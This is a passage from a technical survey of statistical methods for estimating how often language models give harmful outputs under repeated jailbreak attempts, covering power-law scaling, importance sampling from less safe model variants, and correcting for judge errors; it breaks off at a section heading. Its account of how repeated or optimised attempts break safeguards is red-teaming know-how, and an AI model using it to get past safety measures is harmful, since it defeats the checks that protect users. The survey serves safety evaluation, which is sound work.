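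Estimating a and b requires repeated attempts at the same request, although one output per query was the best use of a fixed budget for estimating the overall harm rate. Single attempts can only be used to estimate the average, a/(a + b), which many pairs of a and b share. In a simulation with a = 0.4, b = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of a.

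The fitted values also show why a ranking based on single attempts can be wrong for repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one way of varying the attempts had a fitted distribution of Beta(0.16, 0.44), with an average p(x) of 27%, and another had Beta(0.37, 2.14), with an average of 15%. The second overtook the first by 15 attempts because its larger a made the unbroken share fall faster. At 1,000 attempts, the second had a success rate of 93%, against 75% for the first.

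Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a small a means that risk grows slowly with more attempts, although they at one point describe it as a sign of rapid growth. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is 4 times for a = 0.5 and about 76 times for a = 0.16. Small errors in a therefore cause large errors in the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues forecast that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

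The Beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests at the 5% level in nine of the 12 combinations. Where it fit poorly, too many requests had observed success rates close to 0 or 1. The forecast for large N depends on the Beta being right near zero, and the nine passes do not establish that, because such tests have limited power with 159 requests.

### Requests that never succeed

Under a Beta distribution, every request succeeds eventually, because no request has a p(x) of exactly zero. Some real requests may never succeed, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues allow for this by giving a share π of the requests a p(x) of zero and the others a Beta distribution. Statisticians call such a model *zero-inflated*. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π:

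success rate at N ≈ (1 − π) · {1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · N^(−a)}

Suppose 5% of requests can never succeed, and the per-attempt success probabilities of the rest follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is 31% after 10 attempts each and 13% after 100. A power law through those two points forecasts 2.6% after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 5.8%. The forecast overstates the risk because it ignores the requests that can never succeed, which keep the share from falling below 5%.

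The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a tester may see the curve flatten and conclude that the remaining requests are safe, when some of them could have a p(x) of one in a million. In a short test, a group of impossible requests looks much like a Beta distribution with a very small a. One way of varying the attempts on GPT-4.1-mini gave fitted values of a of 0.15 and 0.16, which could reflect either.

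### Does the power law turn into an exponential?

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (March 2026) reported that adding specially optimised text to each request can change the shape of the curve. The curve stayed close to a power law for a stronger OpenAI model, but for Llama-3.2-3B the unbroken share fell much faster and fitted an exponential.

Their explanation begins with the lowest p(x) among all requests, here called p_min. Suppose the share of requests whose chance of a safe output is within a small relative distance ε of the highest possible, 1 − p_min, is proportional to ε^ν. Then for large N

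U(N) ≈ C · N^(−ν) · (1 − p_min)^N

where C is a constant. If p_min is zero, the last factor is 1 and a power law remains, with ν in the role of a. If p_min is above zero, the exponential factor takes over once N is larger than about ν/p_min. In their plots for Llama-3.2-3B, most requests had almost no chance of a harmful output without the added text. With it, even the safest requests had a chance of about 10%. A factor of 0.9^N reaches 0.5% after only 50 attempts.

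Halder and colleagues also derive both regimes from a physical model of interacting magnets, in which the added text acts like an external magnetic field. They report qualitative agreement for language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The formula above depends only on how p(x) behaves near its lowest value, so it does not require the magnet model.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the power law and the meaning of the crossover. A real test has a finite number of requests, K, so its measured curve is the average of K exponentials. Once the easier requests have succeeded, the hardest one dominates the average, and the measured unbroken share becomes (1 − p_min)^N / K, where p_min is now the per-attempt success probability of the hardest request in the test. The curve for any finite test in which all requests can succeed must therefore end in an exponential, even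 if the wider population of requests follows a perfect power law.

To test this, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests from AdvBench on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most attempts varied the request by adding random noise to the model's numerical input. The smaller the subset of requests, the fewer attempts it took for the curve to turn exponential, so the turning point is not a fixed property of the model.

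The result also depended on which automatic judge labelled the outputs. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the curve turned exponential after about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian was the judge. When HarmBench's classifier labelled the same outputs, the turning point on the fitted curve was about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the test. A human check of 500 outputs found that only 14% of the outputs Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of 97 outputs that only Granite had flagged were harmful. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all outputs for those requests, so its false alarms set an artificial minimum for their measured success rate.

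This is good evidence that finite data and judge errors caused the exponential in these experiments, but it does not show that they caused the one Halder and colleagues saw. Halder and colleagues optimised their added text to raise p(x), and it could have raised p(x) for nearly every request in the wider population. Biroli tested only random variations and states that the theory does not cover methods that refine an attempt step by step.

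### Is the exponent constant?

Biroli also argues that there was never a power law, because p(x) is approximately log-normal across requests. A log-normal density falls faster than any power as p(x) approaches zero, so the exponent of the unbroken share keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

The best evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, where no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share until 5,000 attempts. The exponent measured at each N was:

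| Attempts, N | Granite labels | HarmBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A Beta distribution can also produce a rising exponent. At N attempts its exponent is about aN/(a + b + N), which climbs towards a while N is not much larger than b. But the exponent measured for Granite rises too gradually to fit a Beta. A Beta that matches the Granite values at 300 and 3,000 attempts (a = 0.93, b = 144) would have an exponent of 0.16 at 30 attempts, half the measured value.

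Biroli then compared forecasts based on the first 100 variations of each request with the unbroken share measured at up to 10,000 variations. The paper gives the average errors as logarithms. The next table shows them as factors, so 1.6 means that a forecast was typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.6.

| Model and judge | Biroli's curve | Beta | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
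| 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Biroli's curve did best throughout, though it has five parameters to the Beta's two. Its advantage over the Beta also held on requests left out of the fit. The Beta clearly beat the straight line on the smaller model but not on the larger one, so on real data the gain from fitting a distribution first seems to depend heavily on choosing the right distribution.

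A rising exponent would also explain why most of the forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low. Treating the exponent as constant makes the predicted unbroken share fall too slowly, which understates the risk of repeated attempts. This link is only plausible, since the two studies used different models and varied the attempts in different ways. Biroli's results come from English requests on open models of at most 9 billion parameters, and the long runs cover only the two Qwen models.

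### Data that would settle the dispute

The competing accounts make different predictions about the exponent as N grows:

| p(x) near its lowest values | Exponent of the unbroken share |
|---|---|
| Density proportional to p^(a−1) | settles at a |
| Log-normal | keeps rising slowly |
| A lowest value above zero | rises in proportion to N |
| Some requests with p(x) = 0 | falls to zero |

A researcher could repeat the experiment by Halder and colleagues with many more requests to distinguish a real minimum from an effect of the small test. Under a power law, the smallest p(x) among K requests is roughly proportional to K^(−1/a). With a = 0.5, using ten times as many requests should mean that the exponential begins after about a hundred times as many attempts. If the whole population has a minimum p(x) of 0.1, the exponential should begin after about the same number of attempts however many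 requests the test includes. People would have to check the labels on the hardest requests, because a judge's false alarms also create a minimum that adding requests will not remove.

Telling a constant exponent from a slowly rising one requires many requests that still have not succeeded late in the test. Suppose per-attempt success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution across requests, and a tester records only when each request first succeeds. To measure the exponent between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts with a standard error of 0.1, the tester needs about 41 requests that have not succeeded after 1,000 attempts, which means starting with roughly 1,500. HarmBench's 159 requests would leave four or five, for a standard error of about 0.3. The larger test is feasible because the tester can stop at each request's first success, which takes about 180 attempts per request on average, or some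 270,000 in all.

Testing cannot confirm that a request will never produce a harmful output. After 10,000 attempts without one, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on p(x) of 3 in 10,000. If p(x) were that high, a million attempts would produce about 300 harmful outputs on average.

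## Can a less safe version of the model reveal the rate of the original?

When p(x) is too small for naive sampling, a tester can sample from another model that fails more often and correct for the difference. Developers often have a suitable model because, as Pernice and Aranguri point out, they usually have variants with less safety training.

### Weighting outputs from a second model

Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each output y the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) is its probability under the second. To estimate p(x) for a query x, the tester draws n outputs from the second model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by n.

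For example, if the original model would write a particular harmful text once in a million attempts and the second model once in a hundred, the text counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful output. To see why the estimate is right on average, let H(y) be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) · H(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · H(y)

The right-hand sum is the average of w(y) · H(y) over outputs from the second model, which the tester estimates from a sample. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to p(x).

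This holds only if the second model can produce every harmful output that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original's token probabilities into the second model's. The guarantee is weak in practice because a 10% share of the original limits the ratio for each token to 10, but over 200 tokens the weight could still reach 10²⁰⁰.

Suppose p(x) is 1 in 10,000, the second model produces a harmful output half the time, and every harmful output has the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 outputs from the second model contains about 250 harmful ones, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Naive sampling would need about 5 million outputs for the same precision.

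### Why long outputs give uneven weights

Real weights are not equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If the second model's harm rate is q, then

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − q)/q + V/q]

The first term shrinks as harmful outputs become more common. V is the variance of the harmful outputs' weights divided by the square of their average, and is zero in the ideal case. Making the second model less safe raises q but can raise V much faster.

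V tends to grow with the length of the text because each weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical token is about 20% more or less probable under one model than the other. The variance of the weight's logarithm is then 0.04 per token, or 8 for a text of 200 tokens. The weights are approximately log-normal, so V is about e⁸ − 1, or 3,000. The table keeps p(x) at 1 in 10,000 and q at one half.

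| Length of output | Relative standard error with 500 outputs | Naive samples for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, equal weights | 4.5% | 5,000,000 |
| 50 tokens | 17% | 360,000 |
| 100 tokens | 47% | 46,000 |
| 200 tokens | 345% | 840 |

At 200 tokens, the advantage over naive sampling is almost gone. Half of p(x) now comes from 0.23% of the second model's harmful outputs, each with at least 55 times the average weight. A sample of 500 outputs has a 56% chance of containing none of these, and the estimate then averages half the true rate. In about one sample in 70, a single output has over 1,000 times the average weight, which alone raises the estimate above four times the true rate.

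### How a stable estimate can be too low

The error is harder to notice when the second model fails in a different way from the original. Suppose 90% of the original model's harmful outputs for some query put the dangerous information in a story, and the other 10% state it plainly. The second model states it plainly half the time but almost never puts it in a story.

| | Plain answer | Story |
|---|---|---|
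| Probability under the original model | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| Probability under the second model | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Weight | 0.00002 | 9 |

A sample of 500 outputs has a 99.5% chance of containing no stories. In that case, the tester sees about 250 plain answers with identical weights and reports a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, with a relative standard error of only 4.5%. In the other 0.5% of samples, one story raises the estimate to about 0.018, or 180 times the true rate. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but a tester usually has only one sample.

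### Which diagnostics help?

For weighted samples, the usual formula for the effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

with both sums over the harmful outputs. It equals their number when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one output dominates. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate. A high one proves little, because the formula uses only the weights in the sample. In the story example, it returns a perfect 250. In the 200-token example, the 250 or so harmful outputs are worth less than one equally weighted output, but a sample that misses the heaviest ones would typically give a figure near 10. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed value can stay high however badly the second model neglects some route to harm.

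The tail shape of the weights, ξ, is a better indicator of large weights that the sample missed. Vehtari and colleagues estimate it by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, using a fifth of the sample or three times its square root, whichever is smaller. For 250 harmful outputs, that means 47 weights. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.25 near their cutoff of 0.7, so a single fit cannot reliably distinguish a usable estimate from an unreliable one. In the story example, all the observed weights are equal, so there is no tail to fit.

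A high ξ can also be a false alarm. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, studied the chance that a normally distributed variable exceeds a distant threshold. Their second distribution was the normal distribution that best matches the values beyond that threshold. The sample size needed for a roughly correct estimate stays modest however rare the event becomes. Yet the weights have infinite variance, and for an event with probability 1 in 10,000 the paper's formulas imply a ξ of about 0.95. The paper conjectures that once the sample is large enough for both importance sampling and naive sampling to work, naive sampling may gain accuracy faster as the sample grows further.

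Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the sample size needed for a rare event is roughly e^D. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(w/p(x)) over the harmful outputs that the *original* model would produce. With naive sampling, every weight is 1, so e^D is 1/p(x), or 10,000 in these examples. In the ideal case it is 2. In the 200-token example it is about 110, but the logarithms of the weights vary so much that the required sample size could be 17 times larger or smaller, so a sample of 500 may be too small.

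The theorem is informative only when those logarithms cluster around their average, which they do not in the story example. Beh and colleagues instead give the exact condition that n must be large compared with w/p(x) for nearly all the harmful outputs the original would produce. For a story, w/p(x) is 9/0.0001, or 90,000. The second model would therefore need about nine times as many samples as naive sampling, even though it produces harm 5,000 times as often. Beh and colleagues also prove more generally that a large number of harmful outputs does not guarantee a good estimate.

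The tester can't use either formula to check a finished test, because that would require already knowing the original's harmful outputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the estimated variance is a poor substitute. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below it, whatever the two distributions are and whether or not the estimate is accurate. They suggest requiring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, to be below about 1%. But they give a counterexample, similar to the story example, in which half of the target probability is on a single point that the sample almost always misses.

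Evidence from outside the weighted sample is more useful. A tester could repeat the estimate with a second model that fails in different ways, or draw some outputs directly from the original. In the story example, 50,000 outputs from the original would include five harmful ones on average, while the weighted estimate implies an average of 0.5.

### Choosing the second model

The best second model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original produces them. Every weight would then equal p(x), so one sample would give the exact answer, but building such a model would require knowing p(x). Angell and colleagues look for the closest match among models they can build. They make these models by shifting the original's internal activations so that it refuses less often, with settings that control how far each model departs from the original.

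To choose the settings, they draw outputs from a random assortment of candidates, weight the harmful ones as usual, and keep the settings that make those weighted outputs most probable. This *cross-entropy method* favours a candidate that produces the kinds of harm the original is most prone to, rather than the one that produces the most harm. They ran the search on a tenth of the requests and used the chosen model for all of them. For every original model they tested, with 500 samples per request, the chosen model gave a lower squared error than candidates pushed towards harm at other strengths. The search can still miss a kind of harm that no candidate produces.

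The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five open-weight models described earlier. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 naive ones. Angell and colleagues also report that 500 weighted samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than naive sampling.

That saving is far below the ideal case's factor of 10,000, partly because the test used a reference of 10,000 samples, so matching it with 500 or 1,000 samples can show a saving of at most 20 or 10 times. The reference is also too noisy to check estimates closely at the lowest rates. If only one of the 10,000 outputs is harmful, two estimates could differ by a factor of 200 and both lie within the exact 95% interval for p(x).

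The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference found no harmful outputs. If p(x) is 1 in 100,000, the reference finds at least one only 10% of the time, and it then reports a rate at least ten times too high, so even a perfect weighted estimate would look too low. The smallest nonzero estimate among the published examples, 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, is more than ten million times smaller than any nonzero rate the reference could return. It could be correct, or it could mean that the second model produced harmful outputs in ways the original hardly ever does.

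In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each fault. Weighted estimates were at least as accurate as naive ones at every sample size, and the gain was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot apply it to a closed model. The experiments covered single-turn queries and models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to conversations and reasoning, but the weight then becomes a product over every turn or reasoning token. If the ratios vary as much as in the table above, four replies of 50 tokens would be as hard as one reply of 200.

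Importance sampling does not replace a larger set of queries for estimating the overall harm rate, and neither does sampling more outputs per query. Importance sampling helps more with Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst query, which depend on precise values of p(x) for the ten most dangerous test queries.

### Tests against known rates

To check their estimates at much lower rates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate by other means. In the main set, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. For each ordinary output, the tester adds up the probabilities the model gave that token at each position, stopping once it appears. On average, this sum equals the event's probability, and every output contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest events, whose probabilities were near one in a billion,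 the reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

Yang and colleagues trained the second model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original. When the penalty was too weak, the second model concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates were much too low, as in the story example. When it was too strong, many samples contained no events. They therefore adjusted the penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

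For tokens with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is imprecise, but 128 naive samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. These comparisons with true values are stronger evidence that importance sampling works at very low rates than comparisons with a noisy reference would be. However, the models were small, the outputs were at most 50 tokens long, and a token's appearance is much easier to define and train towards than harm.

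### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe variant but no weights. They create intermediate models by blending the scores that the variant and the original give to each possible next token. Let t be the original's share of the blend, so that t = 0 is the variant and t = 1 is the original. They measure the rate of harmful outputs at values of t where harm is common, plot the logarithm of the rate against t, fit a straight line and extend it to t = 1 to estimate the original's rate.

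The procedure starts at t = 0.95 and moves towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then turns back towards the original and draws more outputs at each step, up to 100, until a step produces no harmful outputs. The line goes through the steps that produced harmful outputs.

Small errors in the measured rates become larger errors in the forecast. Suppose the measured rate is 50% at t = 0.5 and 1% at t = 0.75. A line through these two points forecasts a rate of 2 in 10,000 at t = 1. If the true rate at t = 0.75 is 0.5%, the forecast should be 0.5 in 10,000, so a twofold error in the measurement has become a fourfold error in the forecast. The stopping rule makes such an error more likely because the fit leaves out batches with no harmful outputs. At a true rate of 0.5%, only 39% of batches of 100 outputs contain a harmful one,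 and those batches give a measured rate of at least 1%. This tends to make the line too flat and the forecast too high.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the methods on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that drew no harmful output in 100 attempts and split them by whether they drew at least one in 100,000 attempts. They then scored each method by how well it separated the two groups. The path method did as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, or 20 times fewer without the initial low-compute search.

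This score, the AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher estimate to a random request from the group that drew harm than to one from the group that did not. It measures only ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the requests most likely to draw harm, and is little evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri plot some forecasts beside the rates measured in 100,000 attempts, but do not report an average error.

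The path method also scored higher on ranking than a simple form of importance sampling, which took its weighted samples straight from the less safe variant, without the search that Angell and colleagues use to find a closer match. The comparison doesn't show whether the path method would also beat a well-tuned version.

Pernice and Aranguri describe the straight line as an empirical regularity for rates below 50%, and warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The story example shows one way it could fail. Plain answers become rarer along the path, from half of the variant's outputs to 1 in 100,000 of the original's. A line fitted where plain answers are common would track their decline and miss the stories, so the forecast would be about ten times too low. Unlike importance sampling, the method would make the same error on average however many outputs the tester drew for the fit.

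In return, the path method avoids heavy-tailed weights and works on anything with a pass-or-fail result, including a whole multi-turn red-teaming campaign. Both methods require a less safe model that fails in the same ways as the original.

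## Which errors does a larger sample leave in place?

Suppose the tester in the running example sampled one output for each of 100 million fresh queries. With a perfect judge, the standard error would fall to 0.1 harmful outputs per 100,000. But a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the rate at which the tester's judge would flag outputs as harmful, on this mix of queries and under test conditions. That rate can be very different from the rate of harmful outputs in real use.

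### Judge errors when harm is rare

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its *false-flag rate*, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

g = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. At the running example's true rate, 100,000 outputs include 10 harmful ones on average, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The tester reports a rate of 109 per 100,000, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

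False flags raise the estimate by f(1 − r), and missed harm lowers it by (1 − s)r. When nearly all outputs are harmless, false flags usually have the larger effect. In this example, the estimate would be too low only if f were below about 1 in 100,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

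A judge can agree well with people and still be useless for estimating rare harm. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) and *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, both audited judges against human labels, but on outputs where harm was common.

| Audit | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed | Harm rate, human labels | Harm rate, judge |
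|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models* | 12 of 135 (8.9%) | 19 of 240 (7.9%) | 64% | 62% |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 37% | 45% |

In the first audit, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the same error rates held where only 1 output in 10,000 was harmful, the judge would report about 9%, nearly 900 times the true rate. The false-positive rate would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic, where few harmless outputs touch on dangerous subjects. The raw result also limits this rate, because a judge that flags 4 outputs in 100,000 can't have wrongly flagged more than 4. Correct flags can't exceed total flags either, so the true rate is at most g/s. In the running example, this limit is 121 per 100,000, which is 12 times the true rate.

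### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation above for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

r = (g − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges, with s and f estimated from outputs that people have also labelled. If the tester knows s and f exactly, the correction recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. The next table shows how the result changes when the assumed values are slightly wrong.

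| Assumed f | Assumed s | Corrected rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 (correct) | 0.90 (correct) | 10 |
| 0.0009 | 0.90 | 21 |
| 0.0011 | 0.90 | −1 |
| 0.0010 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 0.0010 | 0.45 | 20 |

An error of 10 per 100,000 in the false-flag rate moves the estimate by 11 per 100,000, which is more than the true rate. The assumed sensitivity would have to be half its true value to cause a similar error. The correction also produces negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one dataset, people had labelled only three missing items to check the judge against, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

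Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes the uncertainty in s and f. For n test outputs, and with n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful outputs in the set that people labelled, it is

Var(r̂) = [g(1 − g)/n + (1 − r)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² · s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

A larger test shrinks only the term with n. In the running example, the n₀ term is much larger than the others, and human labelling is best split at about a thousand harmless outputs for each harmful one. Even with that split, measuring f with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about 10 million labels. If people instead labelled that many randomly chosen outputs and the tester counted the harmful ones, the variance would be about a twelfth as large as with the correction.

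A newer method, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead. It takes the harm rate people find in a random sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of outputs in the full test than in that sample. This is less fragile, but the adjustment helps only if the judge's labels correlate strongly with the human ones. With the running example's judge, it could reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by at most 7%.

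Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking s − f, which is near 1 for a good judge and near 0 for a useless one, before trusting any correction. The judge in the running example scores 0.899, yet its correction is too unstable to use. For rare harm, the tester must therefore also check that f is small compared with r.

### Error rates that change with the model and the harm

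Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the mix of test cases changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether the output is really harmful. This condition often fails, so a tester can't always measure s and f once and reuse them. Fiedler had one model, Mistral Large, judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. A corrected comparison of these two models that used the same error rates for both put them in the wrong order with high confidence.

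The accuracy of LLM judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Using the same pair of error rates for all harms would therefore correct the estimates for some categories too much and others too little.

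The confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates and any dependence between outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which estimates how often reviews of a scientific paper make similar points, does this with a cluster bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 rounds resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's error rates and then applies the correction. The judge made 3 false flags in 94 cases, so the exact 95% interval for its false-flag rate f runs from about 0.7% to 9%. Resampling cannot make such a judge informative about a harm rate of 0.01%.

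### Reading the flagged outputs

It is far more efficient to have people read every flagged output. The harm rate splits into two parts:

r = g · v + (1 − g) · u

Here v is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and u is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. In the running example, people read 109 flagged outputs and find that 9 are harmful. This gives the flagged part of the rate, 9 per 100,000, without requiring a value for f.

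*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how many flags such a review can remove. People labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged in tests of four open-weight models with five attack methods. They labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Four other automatic judges, tested on a balanced selection of these outputs, did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because every harmless output in it had already misled one judge. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a panel of judges cannot replace the human readers.

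People also mislabel outputs. The researchers checked 90 labels from hired workers and agreed with 95% of them. If readers in the running example mislabelled 5% of the flagged outputs, they would count about 14 harmful ones instead of 9. A majority vote of three readers would nearly eliminate this error if their mistakes were independent. The readers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. Readers in *SARSteer* did not see it, but *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict and so biased people towards agreeing with it.

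Reviewing only the flagged outputs leaves out the harmful ones the judge missed, so the estimate is too low. To put an upper limit on how many were missed, people must also read a random sample of unflagged outputs. If they read 3,000 and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 harmful output per 1,000 unflagged ones, or about 100 in the whole test. Lowering that limit to 10 would require reading 30,000 and finding no harm.

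If the judge gives scores, the tester can choose outputs with higher scores more often and count each harmful one as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues sample Pinterest content this way and add a small constant to every weight so that even the lowest-scoring items can be chosen. Sampling by score makes the estimate more precise when missed harm has fairly high scores, but it does little for the guaranteed bound, because harm that the judge scores near zero remains as hard to find as before.

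A tester can also estimate s by giving the judge outputs already known to be harmful. If the judge flags 180 of 200, the exact 95% interval for s runs from about 85% to 94%, and the 9 confirmed harmful outputs imply about 10 in total. This takes little work, but the estimate is valid only if the judge misses harmful outputs in the sample as often as it misses the known examples.

### A clean test with a judge that misses harm

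If a judge catches only a fraction s of harmful outputs, the upper bound from a test of n outputs with none flagged rises from 3/n to 3/(s · n). The change is minor when s is 90%, but the bound becomes 15/n when s is 20%, and there is no bound if the judge catches nothing.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found a similar case in a company's system for taking food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Because the check flagged nothing, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover the true rate from its results.

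The judging model had noticed many of the problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the software broke down or a fixed rule was violated. The defects mostly concerned shopping carts and order confirmations, so the numbers do not transfer to safety tests. The example still shows that a tester should send known harmful outputs through the whole pipeline, from the judge to the final count, rather than check only the judge's answers.

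### A change in the mix of queries

Even with a perfect judge, the estimated rate would be wrong if the test queries differed from those in real use. In the running example, the riskiest 0.09% of queries cause about 90% of the harm. If those queries become twice as common, the overall harm rate rises from 10 to 19 per 100,000, although more than 99.9% of the traffic is unchanged.

The error can go in either direction. Replacing a share δ of the traffic with other queries changes r by at most δ, because every p(x) is between 0 and 1. To guarantee from this bound alone that the rate has not doubled, the tester would have to know that fewer than 1 in 10,000 queries had been replaced.

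A tester who knows what real traffic contains can *reweight* the results. This means sorting queries into groups, measuring the harm rate r_k in each group k, and weighting it by that group's share of real traffic, W_k:

r = Σ W_k · r_k

For example, suppose 1% of test queries are about chemistry, with a harm rate of 0.5%, and the rest have a rate of 0.005%. The overall rate is about 10 per 100,000. If chemistry makes up 2% of real traffic, the reweighted rate is about 15 per 100,000. But reweighting works only if the groups separate risky queries from safe ones. If chemistry stays at 1% of traffic but the dangerous questions within it double, the weights don't change and the estimate doesn't reflect the increase. Grouping by topic is especially unreliable because, as Angell and colleagues found, rewording a request can change p(x) by orders of magnitude.

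Reweighting also fails for kinds of query that the test did not include, because they have no measured rate to multiply by their share of traffic. A new feature, such as access to users' files, can create many such queries at once. If untested queries make up 1% of traffic, they could add anywhere from 0 to 1,000 harmful outputs per 100,000 queries. Comparing a sample of real traffic with the test set would show their share, but only testing them can narrow the range.

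Users also adapt to the model. Someone who finds a query that reliably produces harm can repeat it or share it, so the mix of queries comes to depend on the model's weaknesses. If 1 message in 5,000 becomes a query with p(x) = 0.5, that adds 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages and doubles the running example's rate. A sample of earlier traffic, however large, does not include this adaptation to the new model. A tester can estimate how much harm it would add for an assumed number of such users, but can only measure the actual number after release.

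### Replayed traffic and the rates that followed

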